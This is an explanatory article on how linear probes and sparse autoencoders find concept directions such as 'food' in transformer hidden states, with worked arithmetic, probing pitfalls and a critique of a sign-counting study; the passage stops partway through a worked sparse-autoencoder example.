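# Linear probes and sparse autoencoder features as ways to find concept directions in transformers

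## What is a concept direction in a transformer?

A concept direction is a vector inside a transformer that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as food, the colour red or parts of the body. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, turn each word of a text into a long list of numbers. For many concepts, there seems to be a direction in the space of these lists along which words that carry the concept lie further out than other words. Researchers commonly look for such directions with linear probes or sparse autoencoders. A linear probe learns one direction from words that people have labelled, while a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from unlabelled text, and people work out afterwards what each one stands for. The two methods do not always find the same vector for the same concept.

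### From a word to a vector

Before a transformer processes the sentence "She ate the apple," a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's embedding matrix is a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. If "apple" is a single token, its row is a list of *d* numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) puts *d* in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones. At this stage the list doesn't depend on context, so "apple" has the same numbers in a pie recipe as in a computer review.

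The list then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of layer *l* as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attention}(x^{l-1}, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

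The attention block gathers information from earlier positions, so information about "ate" can end up in the vector for "apple". The feed-forward block works on that vector alone. Each block computes a correction and adds it to the vector. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state, which many papers call an activation. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

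Apart from a rescaling step, each block also reads from the stream linearly, by multiplying the vector by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could therefore rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect the 417th number in the vector for "apple" to mean anything by itself. It makes more sense to look for a concept along a direction, which in general mixes all the coordinates.

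### Measuring along a direction

Projecting a hidden state onto the food direction measures how much "food" it contains. As an invented example in three dimensions, suppose the food direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and the hidden state of "apple" is *h* = (2, 1, 2). Their dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2. Because *v* has length 1, this is also the projection, so "apple" lies two units along the food direction. Subtracting 2*v* from *h* leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), which is perpendicular to *v*.

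If the hidden state of "hammer" is (1, −2, 2), its projection onto *v* is −1, so a cut-off at 0.5 would separate it from "apple". We can also use *v* to change a hidden state. Adding 3*v* to the hidden state of "hammer" raises its projection from −1 to 2, the same as that of "apple", and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged.

A projection grows with the length of the hidden state. Cosine similarity takes length out:

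$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Both hidden states in the example have length 3, so "apple" has a cosine of 0.67 with the food direction and "hammer" has a cosine of −0.33. Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare two candidate directions for the same concept, since their lengths don't matter for that comparison.

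Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that angles between vectors are meaningful only once the geometry of the space is settled. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the first axis is stretched threefold, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. The stretch loses no information, since a probe can compensate by dividing its first coordinate by three. The first coordinate of a vector added to hidden states must instead be multiplied by three. Yao and colleagues therefore treat probe vectors and added vectors as different kinds of object, even though both are stored as *d* numbers.

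### The linear representation hypothesis

The general claim behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, give a version close to common usage, which comes to:

$$h \approx b + \alpha_1 w_1 + \alpha_2 w_2 + \cdots + \alpha_W w_W$$

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *w* is a direction of length 1 for one concept, and each *α* is the strength of that concept in the hidden state *h*. In this version, there are far more directions than dimensions, the directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and almost all the strengths are zero for any one token. For "apple" in "She ate the apple", the strengths of food and fruit might be large, and those of knitting and French law might be zero.

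Only the step from concept strengths to the activation vector has to be linear. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the strengths themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text. Telling apple the fruit from Apple the company, for example, can take many layers. Chris Olah, a co-author, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition of "linear" had conflated two claims, that each concept occupies a single dimension and that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, and a concept that fills a plane could still satisfy it.

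The idea of a concept direction is older than transformers. Earlier systems gave each word one fixed vector, learned from the words around it. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", is closest to the vector for "Queen", as if adding the same vector turned male words into female ones. This arithmetic is less reliable than the famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

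A word such as "tie" can mean a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening, yet a single vector represents all these senses. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors the senses would have had separately. In their mathematical model, the weights match how often each sense occurs. Because a single vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, they decomposed all the word vectors together, looking for about 2,000 shared vectors that could reconstruct any word's vector from just a few of them. A shared vector used for "tie", "shoe" and "jacket" tends to represent clothing. This technique, sparse coding, is the forerunner of the sparse autoencoder.

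Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied dictionary learning to the hidden states of BERT, a 12-layer transformer. They illustrate the older result for fixed word vectors with "apple", whose vector breaks up into 0.22 of "mobile&IT", 0.16 of "fruit", 0.11 of "organism", 0.09 of "dessert" and 0.42 of other things. In a transformer, context can change this mixture. One direction they found responds to the word "left". At the input, its strength did not distinguish the verb ("he left the house") from other uses, but by layer 4 it nearly separated them. A classifier that used only this strength scored 96.5% on F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. They found the direction using unlabelled text and needed labels only to fit the classifier.

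### More concepts than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, along directions that are nearly perpendicular.

A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of *d* small terms, as often negative as positive, which mostly cancel. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√*d*, or 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.01 in ten thousand. The chance that the cosine is larger in size than some tolerance *ε* is at most 2exp(−*dε*²/2). Since *m* directions form about *m*²/2 pairs, as long as *m* is below exp(*dε*²/4), there is a set of *m* directions in which every pair is within the tolerance. With *ε* = 0.1 and *d*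 = 10,000, this limit is exp(25), or more than 70 billion directions.

Elhage and colleagues found that small toy networks make use of this. One network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them, with a final step that set negative values to zero. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.31, so a feature of strength 1 registers as a false 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm when the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far the result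 carries over to full-sized models.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions it takes to keep interference between concepts small. If at most *k* of *m* concepts are active at once, and a single dot product must recover the strength of each one to within a fixed error, then a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough, and no arrangement can use far fewer. The factor of *k*² arises because each of the *k* active concepts may contribute only 1/*k* of the allowed error. This requires cosines *k* times smaller, which by the rule above takes *k*² times the dimensions. Nonlinear recovery needs only roughly *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. With either method, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with *d*, but linear recovery needs many more dimensions than nonlinear recovery when many concepts are active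 in the same hidden state. Garg and colleagues also found that the vector that measures a concept must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other concepts, but the concept directions need not be nearly perpendicular to each other.

### Weak and strong forms

Researchers disagree about how much of the formula holds in real models. Lewis Smith, in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), distinguished a weak form, in which some concepts have linear directions, from a strong form, in which all of them do. The strong form usually includes the condition that few concepts are active at once.

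Smith regarded the weak form as well supported, and there are now many examples of it. But it is hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues observe, a defender can dismiss any counterexample as not being one of the "some". They want each claim to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and an experiment with the board game Othello shows why. On a transformer trained on Othello moves, linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. The board was linearly readable, but finding this depended on how the stones were labeled. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between whether a concept is readable from a hidden state and whether the model uses it to produce its output. A probe can only test whether the concept is readable, so testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as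 changing the hidden state and observing what the model then writes.

The strong form is testable, and some results count against it. For instance, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small. Smith later wrote that his own title would have been better if it had called the strong hypothesis simply wrong.

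*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) still defends the view that every representation is a sum of a limited number of directions from one fixed set. If that is true, sparse autoencoders of different sizes should keep finding the same directions. About 70% of the directions found by an autoencoder with some 4,000 latents (its learned units) had a match in all five larger autoencoders, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. That is better than the method's reputation for instability suggests. But the tested models turn a whole text into a single vector, and recurring directions do not show that every concept has a direction.

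### Two ways to look for directions

A linear probe starts from a human label. For a category such as food, a researcher collects words that name foods and words that do not, runs them through the model, keeps the hidden states from one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights form a vector of *d* numbers, which is the candidate food direction. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) defines a probe as having targets that are independent of the network under study. As Yun and colleagues stress, this means a probe can only test for categories that somebody has already thought of.

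A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state from a few vectors. Its first half, the encoder, turns a hidden state into a long list of strengths, one for each latent, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that latent's vector and adds up the results. This sum has the form described by the linear representation hypothesis, so Zheng and colleagues take the latents' vectors, which are the columns of the decoder matrix, as the concept directions. To find out what a latent stands for, a person or another language model examines the tokens on which it fires most strongly. There may be no latent for a given concept, such as food.

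Here "decoder" always means the second half of a sparse autoencoder, but the word has two other senses in the same literature. The original transformer, built for translation, had an encoder half and a decoder half. Most current language models are based on the decoder half alone, so they are called "decoder-only transformers". Neuroscientists use "decoding model" for a model that predicts features of interest from neural activity, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that this differs from the usage in machine learning. In the neuroscientists' sense, a linear probe is a decoder, while the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, which maps feature strengths to hidden states, looks more like what they call an encoding model.

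## How is a category's direction found from labelled words?

Training a linear probe for food requires words that name foods (members) and words that don't (non-members). The researcher's choice of words, input, layer and fitting method affects which direction the probe finds and how informative its accuracy is.

### Choosing the words

The vocabulary of small children is a convenient first source of labelled words. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) sorts 68 words that children learn early in English into six categories. The foods are milk, juice, water, cookie, apple, banana, bread, cheese, cake, egg, soup and rice, and the body parts are eye, nose, mouth, ear, hand, foot, head, hair, finger, knee, arm and leg. The animals, clothes, vehicles and household objects can serve as non-members of both categories. Longer lists can come from WordNet,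 a database that links words to more general ones. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses WordNet as its working definition of semantic hierarchy. Any list involves judgement. For example, the children's list puts "fish" and "duck" under animals, although people eat both.

Ambiguous words are a bigger problem. "Orange" is a fruit and a colour, and "palm" is part of the hand and a tree. When the model receives such a word by itself, it has no context to indicate which sense is meant, so the hidden state probably reflects more than one. If "orange" is one of twelve food words, the food average includes a twelfth of whatever "orange" shares with "red" and "green". If "orange" is also listed as a colour among the non-food words, the same vector has both labels, and no classifier can get both right. The researcher can leave such words out,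 or label each occurrence in a sentence instead of the word itself, with "she peeled an orange" as food and "an orange scarf" as colour.

Labelling occurrences of a word works only if context moves the hidden state towards the right sense, and context does this imperfectly. In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla built category detectors from single words and tested them on 77 ambiguous words, each in two sentences. "Date" scored 0.88 for fruit when it meant the fruit and 0.58 when it didn't. But "calf" scored lower for body parts when it meant part of the leg (0.63) than when it didn't (0.75). The intended sense scored higher in 77–80% of cases on three models and in 60% on a fourth. Most failures involved categories such as body parts and metals, where both senses of the word are concrete things.

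### How non-members shape the direction

The simplest candidate direction is the average hidden state of the members minus that of the non-members. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a hidden state is a constant plus a sum of concept directions *w* with strengths *α*. The constant cancels, and the difference is:

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = \sum_j \left(\bar\alpha_j^{+} - \bar\alpha_j^{-}\right) w_j$$

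The bars denote averages over each list. Every concept whose average strength differs between the lists contributes to the result, even if it is unrelated to food.

Suppose that foods have strength 1 for "food", "noun" and "physical object", that verbs have strength 0 for all three, and that the directions are perpendicular. If the non-members are verbs, the difference is food + noun + object. Its dot product is 3 with "apple" and 0 with "run", so the halfway cut-off is 1.5. But "elbow", which is a noun and a physical object, scores 2 and is wrongly classified as food. If the non-members are body parts, the noun and object directions cancel, leaving food − body part. Each vector perfectly separates the lists used to find it, but the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.41.

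Many researchers use random words as non-members, so a few members of the category are likely to be among them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts an average over 100 baseline words, and seven of these are foods or ingredients, including bacon, pasta and rice. This does little harm to a difference of means. If the seven are typical foods, the subtraction leaves 93% of the difference between foods and non-foods, so the vector is shorter but has the same direction.

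Random sampling also adds noise, because a different sample gives a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, for several kinds of linear classifier, this variance falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data were consistent with this. For the difference of means, the full covariance is Σ₊/*n* + Σ₋/*N*, where *n* is the number of members, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the members and non-members. Adding thousands of non-members shrinks the second term, but the noise from having only twelve foods remains.

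Adding samples also doesn't make directions from different pools of words converge. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that directions for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets. A report of "the food direction" therefore needs to say which non-food words were used to find it.

### From words to hidden states

The simplest input is the word alone, and Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through the model this way. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), a revised version of the study, put the model's start-of-text token before each word, because every training text had begun with it. With this token, at least one coordinate of the hidden state in Google's Gemma 3-4B separated members from non-members well for all 175 categories, compared with only 137 without it.

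A short prompt gives the model a more natural input. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) averaged each word's hidden states over four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and over all the tokens in each prompt. The four prompts gave similar results, and so did using only the last token. Because they wanted directions for scales such as soft to hard, they could subtract the vectors of ten antonyms from those of their opposites. Food has no antonym, so the choice of non-members matters much more for it.

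Full sentences allow the tightest control, because position and grammar can be the same for both labels. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on pairs of texts with the same structure, only one of which expressed the concept. For food, a pair might be "She put the bread on the table" and "She put the lamp on the table".

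Rarer words such as "artichoke" often consist of several tokens, which the researcher has to turn into one vector. Abdelwahab and colleagues used either the hidden state of the last token, which can include information from the word's earlier tokens through attention, or the average over all tokens up to and including the last. Nalagatla avoided this problem by using only single-token words, but this favours short, common words and can leave very few. The revised study lists 50 words per category, yet in one test on Gemma only 153 of the 175 categories had at least ten single-token words, with a median of 11.

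The best layer to probe depends on the input. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of Llama-3-8B and found accuracy close to 50% at the embedding layer, where the last token of a sentence contains no information about the words before it. If the input is a single food word, however, its embedding can already mark it as food. Nalagatla and colleagues reached mean scores above 0.99 from the embeddings alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and found categories about equally detectable at every depth. The same vector may not work at every layer, though, because in the first version of their study, the coordinates that mattered for a category overlapped between layers no more than chance would predict.

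If the researcher tries all 32 layers and reports the best one, some of its advantage will be due to chance. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% of their examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. With a split like this, the researcher can choose a layer using the validation words, then use the test words only once, to evaluate that layer.

### Three ways to fit the direction

The difference of means is simply:

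$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The cut-off usually lies halfway between the average scores of the two groups. No other classifier does better if both groups are Gaussian clouds of the same size, spread equally in every direction. Real hidden states don't meet these conditions, but the method is fast and needs only two averages, so it works with short word lists.

Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, allows the clouds to be stretched, as long as both have the same shape:

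$$v = \Sigma_w^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here Σ_w is the covariance matrix within each group, averaged over the two groups. Suppose foods and non-foods differ by (2, 1) on average, and the variance within each group is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. LDA divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 1). The first axis gets less weight despite its larger difference because it varies more within each group. The cosine between (2, 1) and (0.5, 1) is 0.8.

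The covariance matrix has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 separate entries, more than three million for *d* = 2,560, and has no inverse if there are fewer words than dimensions. One solution is to add a small constant to its diagonal. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead applies LDA within the 200 directions along which the hidden states vary most. The paper uses the corrected vector only to measure accuracy, and uses the plain difference of means to trace how the model computes a concept.

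Logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It assumes that the log-odds of being a food are a linear function of the hidden state, and chooses *v* and a constant *c* to minimise:

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (v \cdot h_i + c)}\right) + \lambda \|v\|^2$$

The label *y* is 1 for foods and −1 for other words. The last term is the regularisation, which penalises large weights with strength *λ*. It is essential when a hyperplane can separate the training words perfectly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains that without it, longer weight vectors always fit slightly better, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. With stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, that direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the groups. Adam, another common method, gave significantly different results.

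With a penalty, logistic regression has a single best solution, which depends on the penalty's strength, *λ*. A weak penalty gives nearly the widest-gap direction, and a very strong one gives nearly the difference of means. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularisation, the optimiser, the handling of unequal group sizes and the split between training and test data among the choices that affect a probe. The three methods generally give different vectors for the same words because LDA and logistic regression, unlike the difference of means, can compensate for correlated noise.

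### Why high accuracy can mislead

In *d* dimensions, a hyperplane can separate *d* + 1 or fewer points in general position, however they are labelled. General position rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. To prove this, we can write the hidden states of *n* words as the rows of a matrix *X*, with a final column of ones for the cut-off. If *n* is at most *d* + 1, the rows are linearly independent, so *Xu* = *y* has a solution for every list *y* of labels. The last entry of *u* sets the cut-off, and the other entries give a direction that separates the labels perfectly.

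Activations in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-4B have 2,560 dimensions, so a linear probe can separate up to 2,561 words however they are labelled. If a researcher labelled 24 words "food" or "not food" by tossing a coin, a probe could still reach 100% accuracy on them. Even with 5,122 words, a probe could fit half of all possible labellings. Accuracy on the training words is therefore almost no evidence that the probe has found a direction for food, so it has to be tested on other words.

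The probe must be tested on words that were not in its training data, not merely on new sentences. If "bread" occurs in both training and test sentences, a probe can succeed by memorising it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise, using ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. The real task was to label each word's part of speech. The control task gave each distinct word a random label from the same set of 45, and the word kept that label wherever it occurred. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. Hewitt and Liang call this 26-point gap the probe's selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, and its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo.

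Critics have questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves the control task for every word in the training data. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

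When every test word is new, a probe can't predict random labels and control accuracy should be at chance, so random labels can be used to check for leaks between the training and test data. In *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, probes trained on random labels averaged 48–49% on held-out samples, close to chance, while probes for real distinctions peaked at 99% or more.

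Random labels do not detect confounds. In the children's word list, most of the foods are mass nouns, such as milk, rice and bread, while nearly all the body parts are count nouns. A probe that separates the two could be using this grammatical difference, and it would do just as well on held-out foods and body parts. Testing it on "sand" and "gravel", which are mass nouns but not foods, would expose the problem. Word frequency and part of speech are also confounds when the non-members are random tokens, because many of those are rare or not nouns.

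One remedy is to match the lists on these properties. Another is to measure how well a classifier can separate the lists using these properties alone. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on sequences of three to five characters, without any hidden states. For food, such a classifier might pick up the "berry" in "strawberry" and "blueberry". A probe's performance can count as evidence of a food direction only to the extent that it exceeds these baselines.

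Another baseline is to run the whole procedure on a model with random weights. Even an untrained transformer usually gives different words different hidden states, so a probe can memorise the labels of its training words. If it also classified new words as well as a probe on the trained model does, the success would not depend on anything the model had learned.

### The Bag of Dims study

Nalagatla, who works at Amazon Web Services, asked whether finding a category requires a trained probe at all. The study covers 175 categories with 50 hand-picked words each, in Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-32B. Its detector ignores the size of each coordinate of the hidden state and keeps only the sign. Let *p*₊ be the share of a category's words for which a coordinate is positive, and *p*₋ the share in the vocabulary as a whole. The coordinate's score is:

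$$\frac{1 + |p_+ - p_-|}{2}$$

A coordinate's score is 0.5 if its signs don't differ between the groups and 1 if they separate the groups perfectly. The detector keeps the coordinates that score at least 0.75, along with the sign typical of the category for each. A new word's score is the share of these coordinates where its sign matches.

Nalagatla judged the detectors by AUC, the chance that a random member of the category scores above a random non-member. Counting signs gave mean AUCs between 0.975 and 0.993 on the four models. In a direct comparison, a logistic probe reached 0.9997 and counting signs 0.9814, and Nalagatla concluded that a learned rotation adds almost nothing.

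That understates the difference, because counting signs puts 1.86% of pairs in the wrong order, about 60 times as many as the probe's 0.03%. If the non-members are Qwen's whole vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, counting signs would rank about 4,600 of them above the average food word, and the probe would rank about 75 above it. Some of those tokens would be foods, since any food outside the list of 50 counts as a non-member.

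It is also unclear what data the direct comparison held out for testing. The paper reports an 80/20 split only for a separate test on Qwen 3.5-4B, where the logistic probe's AUC on test data rose from 0.9964 with 50 positive examples to 0.9992 with 2,000. Each category has 50 words, and the paper doesn't explain where the 2,000 examples came from. If words were repeated, some could be in both the training and test data. The revised study held out a fifth of the words in a test on Gemma, and counting signs still reached 0.990, so the basic result does not depend on testing with the training words.

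The study reports few results for individual categories. An appendix groups them by the score of their best single coordinate on Qwen 3.5-4B but names only some of them. "Body" is in the top group, at 0.85 or more, and "fruit" is between 0.75 and 0.80. An experiment on changing the hidden state includes numbers, colours and food, but without detection scores.

Two of the checks are reassuring. When the non-members came from related categories, such as food and body parts for animals, the mean AUC was still 0.977. In untrained versions of Qwen and Gemma, no category had a coordinate that reached 0.75, and the best coordinate averaged about 0.61. Chance is enough to explain the part above 0.5, because the best of 2,560 coordinates should score about 0.63 by chance on 50 words. Nalagatla instead attributes it to similarity between the input embeddings.

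The detectors did less well in running text, with mean AUCs of 0.72 to 0.86 on the three models reported. In the revised version, the range is 0.82 to 0.96 across four models.

### Do the signs make a learned direction unnecessary?

Nalagatla claims more broadly that concepts are stored in individual coordinates, so there is no need to look for directions that mix them. The main evidence is that the sign of the logistic probe's weight matched the category's typical sign for 99.9% of the 6,962 coordinates with scores above 0.7. In the revised study, the figure is 91–98%.

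But any direction that mixes many coordinates has a sign pattern too. Suppose food words are shifted along a dense direction *v*, where nearly every coordinate is non-zero. Where *v* has a large positive entry, food words will be positive more often than other words, and a probe will usually assign a positive weight. By selecting coordinates with scores above 0.7, Nalagatla kept only those where the share of positive values differs by at least 40 percentage points between the category's words and other words. Those coordinates should show near-perfect agreement whether the model uses single coordinates or a dense direction.

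Counting signs should also work fairly well for a dense direction. The cosine between *v* and the vector of its signs is:

$$\cos(v, \text{sign}(v)) = \frac{\sum_d |v_d|}{\sqrt{D}\,\|v\|}$$

Here *D* is the number of dimensions. If the entries of *v* are like random draws from a Gaussian, this comes to about √(2/π), or 0.80, whatever the value of *D*. Nalagatla also found that when every coordinate of the final hidden state was replaced by its sign, the model's top five predictions still included its original prediction 60–93% of the time. The same calculation may explain this, since the altered vector probably still pointed in much the same direction.

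The other evidence for single coordinates has the same weakness. Nalagatla concluded that combinations of coordinates don't matter because a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, but logistic regression already combines all the coordinates. With the usual penalty, it also makes the same predictions when the whole space is rotated, so its success can't show that the original axes are special. Pairs of coordinates had nearly independent signs, but this would also tend to be true after a random rotation if the hidden states vary in many directions.

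A direct test would be to subtract the mean from the hidden states, rotate them at random and count signs again. If the AUC stayed near 0.98, the original coordinates would have no special role in detection. If it fell sharply, that would support Nalagatla's account. Neither version of the study reports this test. The original axes may well matter somewhat. The revised version cites a 2023 finding by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah that the residual stream is aligned with them even though the architecture doesn't require it.

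### Flipping the signs

Nalagatla also tested whether the sign patterns affect what the model writes. During a run, Nalagatla reversed the signs typical of a category at every token position in a late layer, then measured the change in the scores of the category's words as next tokens. A drop of 5 divides a word's odds by about 150 if the other scores stay the same. The table gives the change after flipping the category's own coordinates, then the change after flipping the same number of random ones.

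| Category | Qwen 3.5-4B | Gemma 3-4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | −13.9 / −2.9 | −19.1 / −3.3 | −7.2 / −2.3 | −9.0 / −2.1 |
| Colours | −11.8 / −3.2 | −24.3 / −4.1 | −7.0 / −1.1 | −7.4 / −0.2 |
| Food | −10.1 / 0.0 | −20.7 / −2.0 | −5.1 / −1.3 | −6.1 / 0.0 |

This experiment included animals and countries, which each showed no clear response on one model, but it did not include body parts. Flipping random coordinates is an imperfect comparison because a category's coordinates tend to have larger values, so flipping them changes the hidden state more. A better control flipped the coordinates of a different category, except any the two categories shared. This lowered the scores by at most 3.5 and usually by less than 1, which is good evidence that the effect is specific to the category.

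Reversing a coordinate *h_d* adds −2*h_d* to it, which changes the projection onto a direction *v* by −2*h_d v_d*. When *h_d* and *v_d* have the same sign, each flip lowers the projection. Reversing hundreds of coordinates that match the food pattern therefore moves the hidden state far back along any dense food direction with those signs. Nalagatla found that the effect appeared only after about 200 to 500 flips. A dense direction explains this at least as well as coordinates working separately, so the effect is not evidence that the coordinates work separately.

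Forcing the same coordinates to their typical signs did not make the model write about the category. To make it do so, Nalagatla and colleagues' revised study took a different sign pattern from the matrix that turns the final hidden state into next-token scores, and used it to alter the attention blocks in the middle layers. Over four prompts on each of the four models, another language model judged the text both fluent and about the intended category in 15 of 16 cases for food, 12 each for numbers and colours, and 7 for body parts. How well a coordinate detected a category had almost no correlation with its role in this second pattern (0.01 to 0.11), so the coordinates that best detect food are mostly not the ones that make the model write about it.

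## How does a sparse autoencoder find directions without labels?

A linear probe can find only categories that somebody has labeled. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, trains without labels on hidden states, which a researcher can collect by running ordinary text through the model.

### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE for hidden states of *d* numbers has *M* latents, where *M* is usually many times larger than *d*. Its encoder and decoder are:

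$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *z* is the list of *M* strengths, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt hidden state. The matrix *W*_enc has *M* rows of *d* numbers, and *W*_dec has *M* columns of *d* numbers. The vectors *b*_enc and *b*_dec are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If *e_i* is the encoder row of latent *i*, *c_i* is its entry in *b*_enc, and *w_i* is its decoder column, the same equations read:

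$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + \cdots + z_M w_M$$

Each latent has two vectors. The encoder row determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and the decoder column is the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually take the decoder column as the concept direction.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their training loss, averaged over tokens, was:

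$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \,\|w_i\|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths, each multiplied by the length of its decoder column. *λ* sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Without the length factor, training could lower the penalty by halving a strength and doubling its column, which leaves *ĥ* unchanged. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by resetting every column to length 1 after each training step.

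The three SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 fired on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the hidden states. Many latents were dead, meaning they did not fire once in 10 million tokens. The share was 2% in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest, leaving the latter with about 12 million working latents. A common remedy is an extra loss that trains inactive latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that almost all of these SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead latents.

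### "Red apple" in numbers

Suppose that hidden states have three dimensions and an SAE has five latents, for food, red, animal, tool and plural. To keep the arithmetic short, *b*_dec is zero, every latent has an encoder constant of −0.1, and each encoder row equals its decoder column, although the two can diverge during training in a real SAE. The hidden state of "apple" in "red apple" is *h* = (1.2, 1.6, 1).

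| Latent | Encoder row and decoder column | Dot product with *h* | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Red | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Animal | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.00 | 0 |
| Tool | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0 |
| Plural | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.76 | 0 |

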